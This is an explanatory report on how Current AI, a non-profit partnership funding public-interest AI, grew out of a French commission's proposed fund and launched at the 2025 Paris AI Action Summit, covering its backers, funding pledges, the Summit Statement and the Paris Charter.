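# The founding of Current AI and its launch at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

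## From a French proposal for an international fund to the summit's plans, March 2024 to January 2025

Current AI is a non-profit partnership that funds "public interest AI", meaning artificial intelligence developed and governed to serve the public. Martin Tisné, a philanthropy executive and one of France's envoys for the AI Action Summit, founded it at the summit in Paris in February 2025. France and India co-chaired the intergovernmental meeting. According to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025), Current AI was to start with $400 million from the French government, other countries, philanthropies and technology companies.

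The French term is *IA d'intérêt général*, and it is loosely defined in both languages. Advocates usually have in mind open-source tools, reusable datasets, and some way to check on the people who build the systems. In cancer research, for example, the organisers argued in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that society was missing chances to fight the disease with AI because data are scarce and public interest projects are scattered. In its launch press release, Current AI (2025) listed openness and accountability among its aims and explained accountability as "robust frameworks for transparency, auditing, and public engagement".

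The plan for such an institution goes back at least to March 2024, when a commission advising the French government proposed an international fund for public interest AI. Tisné was a member of that commission, and one of its co-chairs then organised the summit. The evidence that Current AI is the same fund under a new name is decent but circumstantial, and it depends on a series of official papers in which the name of the proposed institution keeps changing.

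### Two safety summits, then an "action" summit

The Paris meeting was the third of a series. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described it, that summit drew attention to misuse or loss of control of "frontier" AI, the most advanced systems. The British capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank; Paris would take in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 technology companies signed commitments on frontier AI, by the count of Hersey (2025), in *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France, Europe or the world?*

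France wanted its summit to differ from the earlier ones and dropped "safety" from the title. Anne Bouverot, whom President Emmanuel Macron had put in charge of the preparations, explained why in July 2024 on the Washington AI Network podcast, *Episode 25* (2024). She thought that talk of safety tends to make people focus on risks, and that a third summit had to show the public that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted it to take stock of existing voluntary commitments rather than add new ones. The Carnegie Endowment was more critical the same month, saying France had given frontier risks lower priority to promote its own vision of AI governance.

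In the same interview, Bouverot called public interest AI the summit's main deliverable. She was thinking of countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and parts of Europe, that lack a strong technology sector. They would get practical training and help with access to computing power and data. She did not mention a fund, although she had signed off on a proposal for one four months earlier.

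### The Commission's fund

The French government appointed its Artificial Intelligence Commission in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley Park summit. It had fifteen members and was chaired by Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission submitted its report to Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a notice from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Most of the report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), deals with training, computing power, access to data and research careers in France. It makes 25 recommendations, which would cost about €5 billion a year for five years. The international proposals take up five pages near the end.

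The Commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI but thought none amounted to governance, because they were scattered and non-binding and no single one had the resources or legitimacy for the job. It therefore wanted a coalition of like-minded countries to found a World AI Organization by treaty. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and individuals from research, companies, territories and private bodies working in the general interest would hold the rest. The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, review the state of the science as the IPCC does for climate, and choose directions for projects of worldwide benefit. A second body, the International Fund for Public Interest AI, would pay for those projects.

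The Commission proposed that the fund support free and open-source AI services, independent research projects, and innovations in fields such as the environment, science and health, and suggested a budget of around €500 million a year. It explained at greater length why the fund should be separate from the World AI Organization. Setting norms is political work, and a body that also handed out money could face conflicts of interest. Choosing and monitoring innovative projects requires specific expertise. The fund would rely on donations, while the organisation would rely on statutory dues. A separate fund could also have more board members from outside government.

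The third proposal, "1% AI", was for everyone investing heavily in computing power to pledge 1% of it to developing countries. The Commission also suggested that France promote international funding of AI "commons", meaning shared resources and above all data, but it did not assign this task to the fund.

In its table of expenses, the Commission priced the whole diplomatic initiative at €300 million over five years, but a fund of €500 million a year would need €2.5 billion over the same period. The Commission did not reconcile the two figures. Presumably France was to contribute at most an eighth of the fund and other donors the rest.

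The report's executive summary included the fund, but Bouverot left it out of the seven recommendations she highlighted when she presented the report to a parliamentary office on 26 March 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). The last of the seven was a diplomatic initiative for the world governance of AI, and she called France's hosting of the next summit an opportunity for it.

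Bouverot has given slightly inconsistent accounts of whether the report or the decision to host the summit came first. On the July podcast she said that France had volunteered to host partly as a result of the report. But the Commission was already writing about a summit to be held in France in late 2024 or early 2025, and recommended that governments set up the World AI Organization there. In February 2025, she told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that Macron had made the decision more than a year earlier, which puts it before the report came out (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). So the Commission wrote its international chapter with a French summit in mind.

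### Bouverot, Tisné and the working groups

Bouverot's two roles are not in doubt either. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, a short biography, has her both as co-chair of the Commission and as the president's Special Envoy for the summit. Under her, five thematic envoys each led one track of the work:

- Martin Tisné: public interest AI
- Sana de Courcelles: the future of work
- Roxanne Varza: innovation and culture
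- Guillaume Poupard: trust in AI, where the safety agenda of the earlier summits now sat
- Henri Verdier: global governance

Each envoy worked with a "contact group" of officials, companies, researchers and civil society organisations from around the world. The groups had been at work since June 2024, according to *AI Action Summit* (2024), a French note to other EU governments that the secretariat of the Council of the European Union circulated that November. An international steering committee gave them general direction. The organisers' press kit lists more than 700 participants in the contact groups and some 40 countries and institutions on the committee, but the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a web page from late January, lists more than 800 and some 30. The ministry's English page also calls Tisné's theme "Public Service AI", presumably a loose translation.

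Tisné came to this from philanthropy. According to his biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank, he was vice president of Luminate, a philanthropic funder, and in November 2023 became chief executive of the AI Collaborative, which is part of the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He was already familiar with the idea of pooling donors' money for AI in the public interest. Luminate's undated *Martin Tisné discusses recently launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund* is about a television interview he gave on a fund for research into AI in the public interest, started by Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) shows that a group of foundations, alongside US Vice President Kamala Harris, announced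 a joint effort under nearly the same slogan in the month he took over the AI Collaborative. The idea thus has roots in American philanthropy as well as among French officials, and Tisné had ties to both.

*Our AI* (2024), a shorter English version of the Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, lists him as a member of the Commission, along with Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral. This is the firmest documentary link between the proposed fund and the founder of Current AI, but it does not show that the fund was his idea. The members sat in a personal capacity, met every week with fifteen rapporteurs, and approved a text that they described as a majority consensus. It is not known who first suggested the fund.

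The date of his appointment as envoy is also unclear. In the November note, France mentioned five thematic envoys without naming them, and in the press kit the organisers named him without giving a date. His contact group had met three times since June 2024, so he was probably in post by that summer. Neither document explains how he got the job. The obvious explanation is that Bouverot knew him from the Commission, but that is only an inference. He kept his other job. On the eve of the launch, Fortune described him as both chief executive of the AI Collaborative and France's envoy. He was therefore shaping a new institution on behalf of the French state while running one of the philanthropies that would pay into it.

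His group included more than 200 people. According to the organisers, it consulted dozens of countries and hundreds of companies and civil society organisations. It aimed to develop "common goods" that any state or organisation could reuse, covering data, open models and citizen participation.

### Platform, incubator, foundation

By late November 2024, France had proposed something close to an institution to provide the help that Bouverot had talked about in July. In its note to EU ministers, France listed three things that "could be" the main deliverables of the summit. The first was "an innovative global platform to support AI capacity building for all", alongside other solutions for computing capacity or expertise. Capacity building is a development aid term for helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to do something themselves. France put no sum on the platform and didn't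 mention donors or grants, so nothing in the note itself suggested a fund.

The press kit is undated, but it includes full-year figures for 2024 and describes events in February as upcoming, so the organisers must have finished it in January 2025 or just after. Their emphasis had moved from skills to who controls the technology. They set out three problems with the way AI was developing. Inequality was growing between those who control AI and those who merely use it. A few private firms held most of the progress, which threatened the sovereignty of countries with no leverage over them. Opportunities were also being missed, for example in cancer. France's answer was "a new global platform that can serve as an incubator". Elsewhere in the kit, the organisers asked for public and private backing for datasets, open-source tools and the training of talent.

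The rest of the Commission's plan had meanwhile disappeared. In March 2024 the Commission had put the World AI Organization first, with the fund alongside it. In the press kit, the summit's organisers wrote that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and proposed to coordinate existing bodies. The 1% pledge is also missing from the November note. If the platform continued the fund, it did so without the rule-making body that the Commission had designed the fund to complement.

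On 7 February the Council's secretariat sent EU delegations a revised draft of the summit declaration, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The draft now capitalised the platform's name: "Founding members have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". It described the launch in the past tense, although the launch was still four days away, and gave the number of participating countries as "XX". It also combined the two earlier versions, taking capacity building from November's and the incubator and the concern about fragmentation from the press kit. It mentioned money only as "financing", one of eight kinds of support listed.

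In Paris, though, Bouverot told the deputies on 5 February to expect a foundation, *une fondation de l'IA pour l'intérêt général*, which would support databases and open-source tools. The committee's chair, Bruno Fuchs, said that she had recently spoken of €2.5 billion over five years. That is €500 million a year, the same as the Commission's figure. The match is the best evidence that the 2024 proposal was still serving as the template, but it may be a coincidence, since two sets of planners could separately arrive at such a round number. Neither of them mentioned the Commission's fund in that exchange, and Bouverot did not repeat the figure in her reply. The shared purposes, such as open-source tools and work across borders, also suggest a link, but they are common to most schemes of this kind.

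The new foundation may well have drawn on more than one proposal. In September 2024 the UN's high-level advisory body on AI recommended a global AI fund to narrow the divide between countries, according to a later United Nations report. The planners in Paris knew the body's work, since France's November note referred to its recommendations, though on governance and not on funding. Tisné described the goal as creating a financial vehicle, according to Computer Weekly, a term closer to "fund" than the earlier "platform" or "incubator".

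The terms used for the new entity still varied on 10 February. Hersey reported from a briefing by Macron's advisers that officials were calling it a "foundation", while elsewhere it was called "Public Interest AI". One adviser, Ombeline Gras, described a government-led body based in Paris that would begin with 60 nations. Hersey translated its French title as the Global Partnership on AI, the name of a forum France and Canada had started in 2020, so some of those details may belong to the older body. Fortune used the name Current AI the same day.

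## The launch in February 2025: announcement, money and backers

Current AI officially launched on Tuesday 11 February 2025, the second day of the summit, but most of the news was out by Sunday 9 February. That day, the organisation announced that 11 technology executives were backing it. It also announced $400 million in funding and an eventual goal of up to $2.5 billion, according to the Inquirer's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025).

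### The open letter and the launch

The executives had signed an open letter asking governments, companies and civil society groups to help create "new global public goods in AI". They wanted publicly accessible datasets, which they expected to help researchers study diseases such as cancer and give start-ups something to build on (Kahn, 2025, *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*). They did not specify what the datasets would contain. They also asked for incentives to develop smaller, open models that do less harm to the environment, and for more research on how AI affects people in schools, healthcare and home care.

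Current AI published much the same programme two days later, so the letter is better treated as part of the launch than as an independent call for it. On Monday Tisné (2025) thanked the signatories on Bluesky for supporting Current AI. Some of them run companies that would probably benefit from a fund for open-source AI. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, and Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, which gives away some of its models and sells access to others. Kahn counted ten initial signatories and Current AI counted eleven, presumably because one person signed late.

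Fortune described the plans in detail on Monday morning, saying the French government was about to announce them. Lomas, in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*, dated the announcement to Monday. But the formal date is Tuesday, which is the date on Current AI's press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), and the day Tisné posted that the organisation "officially launches".

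### What Macron announced

Desmarais reported in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*, a Euronews round-up, that Macron launched Current AI on Tuesday, and Computer Weekly also credited him with the launch. His documented role is smaller. Current AI had given reporters a written statement from him on Sunday, and quoted it in its press release. In it he said that the partnership "can change the world of AI" by giving many partners access to data, infrastructure and computing power. He expected this to help build AI industries in France and Europe and to diversify the market. He did not mention money or what France would contribute.

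Macron also gave two speeches at the summit. The first, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), came at the end of Monday, a day attended by many investors and company heads. He focused on €109 billion of private investment in France and did not mention Current AI, which isn't very surprising given the audience. He left "how to protect public interest" for the next day's discussions with heads of state and government.

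On Tuesday Macron asked for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY* lists his main messages that day as innovation, trust and international governance. Neither account mentions Current AI. Both are short and may well have left out a brief mention, but it does not seem to have been one of his themes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did mention it by name at the summit, calling the launch "an important contribution" to building AI capacity around the world, according to Computer Weekly.

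The French presidency nevertheless publicised the launch on its own website. SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* lists an Élysée web page, dated 11 February, whose address contains the press release's headline in French. Macron also endorsed Current AI in writing, but there is less evidence that he presented it to the summit in person.

### Who backed it

Current AI sorted its backers into four classes and did not explain what a backer had to do to belong to each.

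| Class | Members | Apparent commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Core partners (7) | AI Collaborative, French government, Google, Ford Foundation, MacArthur Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Salesforce | Money, in undisclosed amounts |
| Country partners (9) | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland | Political support; money in France's case, unclear for the rest |
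| Supporters (5) | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI | Unclear, perhaps smaller sums |
| Champions (11) | Niklas Adalberth (Norrsken), Jonas Andrulis (Aleph Alpha), Eléonore Crespo (Pigment), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Brent Hoberman (Founders Forum), Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn, Greylock), Ren Ito (Sakana AI), Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Patrick Pérez (Kyutai), Fidji Simo (Instacart), Anastasia Stasenko (Pleias) | A signature on the open letter, and advice |

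The core partners are the most likely to have promised money. In one version of the release, Current AI named France and the AI Collaborative, then introduced Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur and McGovern foundations as "other funders". It mentioned the Ford Foundation only in the list at the end, but Fortune counted Ford among the main philanthropic funders. In the version distributed through PR Newswire, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), Current AI changed the phrase to "other funders and partners", so it is slightly less certain that all of them were giving money.

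Neither version lists any core partner's share. The MacArthur Foundation called itself a founding partner in its own announcement and repeated the $400 million total, but did not disclose its share. Much later, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* put France's initial contribution at €100 million, about a quarter of the total.

It is less clear whether the other governments paid anything. Current AI attributed the $400 million partly to "other leading governments". Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital accepted this, telling Computer Weekly that "people are putting their hands in their pockets" and including individual countries among them. But Current AI described the governments as agreeing only to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest. The French foreign ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) later described governments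 signing a charter to that effect, which they could do without spending anything. It therefore seems safer to assume that every country except France gave only political support. Accounts also differ on the number of governments, from eight to eleven.

Fortune guessed, apparently from the labels alone, that the supporters had committed less money than the core partners. All five supporters have a leader among the champions, so some of these organisations may have joined the list because their chief executive or founder did. The other six champions signed without their companies joining. The four lists have 32 entries in total, or 26 separate backers if France counts once and each supporter counts together with the executive who signed the letter. Perhaps seven of those backers were contributing substantial sums.

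### $400 million, and $2.5 billion to come

The press release called the $400 million an "investment", Fortune called it an endowment, and Lomas wrote of pledges. These terms imply different amounts that Current AI could spend each year. A foundation with an endowment normally keeps the capital and spends the returns. At 5% a year, a common payout rate among American foundations, $400 million would provide $20 million annually. If the backers had promised grants to be spent outright over five years, Current AI would have $80 million a year. "Investment" is probably the least accurate term if it implies a financial return. According to The Next Web, the organisation's later chief executive told the news site TechCrunch that the backers were funders, not investors.

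The funding announced at the launch is best described as pledges, because Current AI did not publish a payment schedule at the time or say that any money had arrived. It also did not separate cash from other help, such as staff time or computing credits, which technology companies often donate.

The currency is uncertain too. Desmarais converted $400 million to €387 million at that week's exchange rate, while the foreign ministry's May memo gave the initial investment as €400 million. The ministry most likely kept the number and changed the currency sign. It also miswrote the name as "Current IA".

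The larger goal was also still in euros at the Assemblée nationale hearing on 5 February, and by the weekend it was $2.5 billion. The version of the release that MacArthur hosts omits the target, but the press had it by Sunday, so Current AI did not add it as an afterthought.

Current AI wrote that it aimed to raise "a total of $2.5 billion over the next five years". That total seems to include the first $400 million. If so, Current AI had secured 16% of its target at launch and still had to raise $2.1 billion, or $420 million a year. Lomas understood the target as $2.5 billion *more*, which would make $2.9 billion in all.

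On the natural reading, the target averages $500 million a year. The French AI Commission's €500 million a year comes to about $517 million at the same exchange rate, so the two plans were almost the same size. But the Commission proposed an annual budget, while Current AI started with less than one year's worth of funding and hoped to raise the rest over time.

### Beside €109 billion

Macron had announced the €109 billion in a television interview on Sunday evening, the same day as the open letter. He called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure. According to Desmarais, the €109 billion included €30 to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus and €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. Current AI's €387 million is about 0.36% of the French total, and the full $2.5 billion would be 2.2%. Lomas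 called the sums "small beer" by the standards of AI investment.

The newsletter cafetech wrote in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* that the summit, officially about AI in the public interest, had turned into an effort to promote France. Macron's Monday speech supports that criticism. He advertised 35 sites for data centres and plentiful nuclear electricity, and told investors to "plug, baby, plug".

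The ratio is a weak measure of the French state's priorities, though. The €109 billion was private money, and the companies behind it expected a return on buildings and chips in France. Current AI drew its money from several governments and foundations and was to give it away, much of it abroad. A fairer test would compare France's own contribution with its other public spending on AI, but France did not publish its contribution at the launch. The ratio does show that Current AI could do little by buying the same things as the private investors. It would have to fund much cheaper work that they had no reason to pay for.

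### Why data came first

Tisné thought he had found such work. He told Fortune that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, not access to computing power. Developers can collect text and images from the internet, but much of the data they would need for a model that helps to treat cancer or analyse government policy is not there. Governments hold some of it in forms the public cannot easily use, and they could also create valuable datasets that private companies cannot. A funder could pay to have such data prepared and opened up, provided this was done securely and protected people's privacy.

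The first of Current AI's three areas of work was data, especially "locally relevant" datasets in media, healthcare and education. The organisation also named linguistic diversity as a focus. The foreign ministry's memo adds the protection of children from AI risks and the controlled sharing of data in education, health and science.

Tisné also wanted to support smaller models built for specific uses. He argued that such models are easier to check for bias and deploy safely, and that they take less energy to train and run. Bouverot had made a similar case to the deputies on 5 February, describing small, specialised open-source models as a third way between the Americans and the Chinese.

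The two arguments depend on each other. If the goal is a modest model for one medical task, good data may well matter more than extra chips. That is much less plausible for large general-purpose models. At the same hearing, Benoît Tabaka of Google France, whose parent company was about to become a core partner, told the deputies that infrastructure was the primary challenge. He said a company developing AI models has to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, notably because computing power is expensive. Tisné offered no figures to support his view, which is best understood as a claim about the kind of AI he wanted to fund.

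In his statement, Macron promised partners computing power as well as data and infrastructure, but Current AI promised "open-source tools and infrastructure" and did not list computing power among its areas of work. Perhaps Macron's office was still thinking of the platform France had described in November, which was meant to help countries with computing capacity, or he may have used the term loosely. At launch, Current AI had no published plan for buying or sharing chips, and $400 million would not have bought much computing power anyway.

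The second area was openness. Tisné thought the market "could go either way", towards a few firms with proprietary models or towards wide access through open ones. He wanted to fund a "resilient open source AI ecosystem", and thought almost every country outside the United States and China shared this interest. Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, told Computer Weekly that the mood had changed since Bletchley Park, where open-source AI "was framed as a risk".

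Google was one of the core partners. Tabaka told the deputies that the company had chosen not to make Gemini, its most powerful model, open source, so that it could control how people used it. It had released a separate open model, Gemma. A company that keeps its most powerful model closed can fund open datasets and small models with little risk to its main business. This may help explain why Google was willing to join, and it gives some reason to doubt that Current AI would challenge the concentration of power that worried Tisné.

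The third part of the programme was accountability. Current AI wanted to make grants for transparency, auditing and public engagement, and to develop ways of measuring AI's social and environmental impact. This was the least developed part of the programme, with no example of a project or of an institution to carry out the audits. For work in poorer countries, the organisation said it would cooperate with existing donor groups, such as the AI for Development Funders Collaborative.

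### A partnership or a foundation?

Current AI consistently called itself a partnership. Fortune, Computer Weekly and Desmarais called it a foundation, as did the foreign ministry, which described a *fondation* hosted in Paris and open to the whole world. Tisné told Computer Weekly that his financial vehicle would be a "North Star" for public financing. The Next Web later called Current AI a "nonprofit".

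These descriptions are compatible in ordinary speech, since a group of partners can set up a non-profit that makes grants, but they differ more in law. "Partnership" in this sense is not a legal form, while French law reserves the word *fondation* for a few types of body with their own rules on assets and purpose. Many French non-profits are associations, which are much easier to set up. At the launch, Current AI did not state which form it had taken or whether it had yet registered anywhere. It named a founder but no chief executive or board. The press contact on the PR Newswire release was an address at the AI Collaborative, the philanthropy that Tisné was still running. Quite possibly the backers had a name and a website but had not yet created a separate legal entity.

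## How the launch fitted the summit's declaration and the Paris Charter

On 11 February 2025, governments backed two documents that bear on Current AI. About 60 countries and regional bodies signed the Summit Statement, the declaration that closed the meeting, and ten countries endorsed the much less noticed Paris Charter. The name "Current AI" appears in neither, so working out what the governments had agreed to means comparing texts and lists.

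### The Summit Statement

The Statement has six numbered paragraphs in the Élysée's English version and applies only to civil uses of AI. Its signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- deploying AI in ways that are good for work and labour markets
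- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance

The declaration lists three actions to deliver these priorities. The first, the Platform and Incubator, is the only one meant to help people build things. The other two are modest. The signatories noted that they had discussed AI and energy, a first for these summits, and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

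According to the Statement, the Platform's "founding members" had launched it to strengthen existing public and private initiatives and make them less fragmented. It would support digital public goods, such as datasets and software that anyone can reuse, as well as technical assistance and capacity building in data, model development, openness and transparency, audit, computing power, talent, financing and collaboration. The Statement gave no budget and did not explain who would run the Platform or choose its projects.

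A footnote lists nine founding members, all governments. The official French translation, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the same nine but calls the Platform "a large platform and an incubator", which sounds more like two bodies than one. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) omits the footnote, so it doesn't identify the founding members.

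### Was the Platform Current AI?

The Platform and Current AI were probably connected, and the best evidence is who took part in both. According to the organisers' press kit, the Platform was a project of Tisné's working group, and he went on to found Current AI. Eight of the Platform's nine founding members were also among Current AI's nine country partners. Around 100 countries were at the summit, so this overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

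People who followed the summit also treated Current AI and the Public Interest AI Platform as one. The British technology trade association techUK, in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, put Current AI's name in brackets after "Public Interest AI Platform" when summarising the Statement. A member of the summit's steering committee called Current AI "a global foundation and incubator" in *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?*, a blog post from the non-profit Partnership on AI. When the French foreign ministry reviewed the summit's results in May 2025, it put the launch of Current AI first and did not mention a separate platform.

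The planners may, however, at one point have had two things in mind, an intergovernmental platform and a foundation to pay for it. The newsletter Transformer's *Leaked*, an article about a draft of the Statement dated 30 January, described the Platform separately from plans for an "AI Foundation", which Politico had found in a leaked slide deck. Governments, companies and philanthropies were to fund the foundation. Its projects would include linguistic diversity, tools for trust and safety, and a "global media trust" through which news outlets could negotiate jointly with AI companies. This foundation is recognisably Current AI, which named the first two among its focus areas. The Platform was also supposed to help with computing power, which Current AI left out of its programme. Current AI is perhaps most safely described as the institution the French created to do most or all of the Platform's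 work.

### The Paris Charter

The second document, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), is closer to an argument for Current AI. The ten governments wrote that the public interest "manifests differently for different communities, countries, and contexts" and requires public participation, but they did not define it. They set one limit, that nobody should develop or deploy AI in areas where it is incompatible with international human rights law. But they thought safeguards were not enough without an "affirmative vision", which included open public goods and an alternative to the concentrated market.

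The governments called the availability of high-quality, well-governed data "the main bottleneck" for public interest AI. They wrote that the problem is usually assumed to be a lack of affordable computing power, and they accepted that this market suffers from concentration. Tisné had also used the word "bottleneck" to Fortune the day before, and the governments offered no more evidence for the claim than he did. They added that new ways of accessing data had to respect privacy and data protection law, because people and institutions will not share data with systems they distrust.

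The Charter makes the same case for small models as he does, though the governments added that such models can be designed for local needs and require less data. This is slightly at odds with the previous point, since data should be less of a bottleneck for models that need less of it. The governments presumably meant that the problem is data quality. A model that answers farmers' questions in a minority language may need only a modest dataset, but nobody has collected it yet.

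The governments set out three principles. The first is openness. They observed that the supply of open AI depends largely on a few companies' decisions to partly open their foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt. They wanted an ecosystem of standards and tools that could support open models more reliably. The second is accountability, for which they relied on enforcing existing national and international rules and on giving researchers and civil society the means to scrutinise AI. The third is participation and transparency, which they called prerequisites for democratic governance.

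Their promises take up much less space. They supported "the establishment of a global initiative for AI in the public interest" and committed to uphold the Charter's values. They also undertook to identify their contributions, and agree on shared objectives in selected areas, by 30 June 2025. That deadline was less than five months away, and it is the only part of the Charter that an outsider could easily check. The commitment was still weak, because a contribution could be a dataset or a few experts instead of money, and a government could identify one on time without ever delivering it.

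The governments that endorsed the Paris Charter backed the creation of an initiative but left open what each would give it. The French foreign ministry later put this somewhat more strongly, writing that ten governments had signed a charter committing them to support Current AI. That reading is still fair, because the Charter calls its endorsers "country partners", the label Current AI used in its press release, and SCAI's list of Élysée web pages shows that the French presidency posted both documents on the same day.

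### Eight, nine, ten or eleven governments

Reports of the launch give four different numbers of supporting governments, mostly because there are three slightly different official lists. All three include Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia, and they differ only in whether they include India and Switzerland.

| List | The eight common countries | India | Switzerland | Total |
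|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members of the Platform (Summit Statement) | Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
| Country partners (Current AI) | Yes | No | Yes | 9 |
| Endorsers of the Paris Charter | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |

India co-chaired the summit but is missing from Current AI's list, most likely because of timing. The MacArthur Foundation's copy of the press release, which includes the list, has "eight governments". The PR Newswire version is almost identical but has "10 governments", so India may have confirmed after Current AI drafted the first version. Switzerland may have confirmed too late for the Statement's footnote. These are guesses, as neither government explained the omission.

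The figure of eight probably leaves out France, which the release had already named as a funder. Fortune explicitly counted France plus "eight other countries". Each of the two shorter lists has nine names. Computer Weekly reported nine governments but named ten, perhaps because its reporter took the number and the names from different documents. Ten governments backed the Charter, as both Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* (2025) and MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025) confirm.

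Desmarais gave a figure of eleven, which matches none of the lists. Desmarais also included Slovakia, which is on none of them, and described Switzerland as a member of the EU. The figure may come from mistakenly adding Slovakia to the Charter's ten, which include Slovenia, or from confusion with the eleven executives who signed the open letter. Ten is the best figure for governments that supported the idea at launch.

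### Who signed the Statement, and who refused

Far more countries signed the Statement, but counts of its signatories also vary. The Élysée's English version has 73 entries, with Estonia listed twice. Fifteen are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, Partnership on AI and Hugging Face, which also supported Current AI. The French and Canadian versions list 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and Brazil signed, as did all 27 EU member states. The French foreign ministry's figure of 64 probably includes those 60 plus the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

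None of these signatures was a pledge to Current AI. EU member states approved the Statement in a written vote that ended on 6 February, and the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) lists it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The news site eWeek also described the Statement as asking for a "non-binding pledge". Even if the Statement had been binding, its sentence about the Platform would not have committed most signatories to anything, because it only reports what the founding members had done, and 49 of the 58 countries were not founding members. CSIS wrote that the signatories had agreed to launch the Platform, which overstates what a country like China took on by signing.

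Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. The British government told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it agreed with much of the text but that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington and said it had signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the declaration the government disagreed with. John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, thought the refusal came partly from strategic alignment with the United States and partly from an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

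The American government did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Reuters. CSIS reported that the government objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which warned against excessive regulation, is the best public guide to the administration's thinking. None of the reported objections, British or American, concerned the Platform. The refusals therefore did Current AI little direct harm, and most of its core partners were American companies and foundations. But the refusals also meant that two governments with a lot of money and AI expertise were unlikely to join it soon.

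### Would it loosen the hold of a few companies?

Partnership on AI welcomed the launch because it thought coordinated work on open datasets, smaller models and accountability would be crucial to finding ways of using AI that benefit society. Its support was unsurprising, since it had helped to steer the summit and was on one list of the Statement's signatories. Mike Bracken of Public Digital, an outsider, was just as enthusiastic. He told Computer Weekly that he had attended many government events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and that the ones that matter produce institutions and money. He considered Current AI far more important than the Statement.

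Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, supported the French effort to build "a decentralised and open public interest AI ecosystem", but expected it to fail without an equally strong commitment to highlighting how far a few large firms had distorted the market. Those firms control the infrastructure and the routes to customers, so they are best placed to profit from what others build. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute said large companies had used open-source communities as free labour and built their own products on the results. Google, for example, could use any dataset that Current AI paid to open up.

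In the Charter, the ten governments acknowledged market concentration and presented public goods as an alternative to it. Tisné hoped that open models would keep a few firms from dominating the market. This plan would create alternatives to the dominant companies, but Kak and Myers West wanted governments to confront those companies as well. The Charter includes no measures on competition. The governments also called data the main bottleneck, which drew attention away from computing power, where concentration is arguably worst. Strait conceded that open tools can make competition more equal if they give other organisations what private companies already have. The Charter's approach might work reasonably well for small, specialised models, but it is hard to see how it would weaken any company's control of cloud computing.

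Abeba Birhane, who leads the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Lab, thought that much "public interest" AI amounts to giving the public more AI, or feeding corporate models better data, on the assumption that technology can solve social problems. The governments ruled out AI that conflicts with human rights and promised that affected communities would take part in deliberations, but they did not consider that a community might decide it wanted less AI.

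### A missed opportunity, and safety pushed aside

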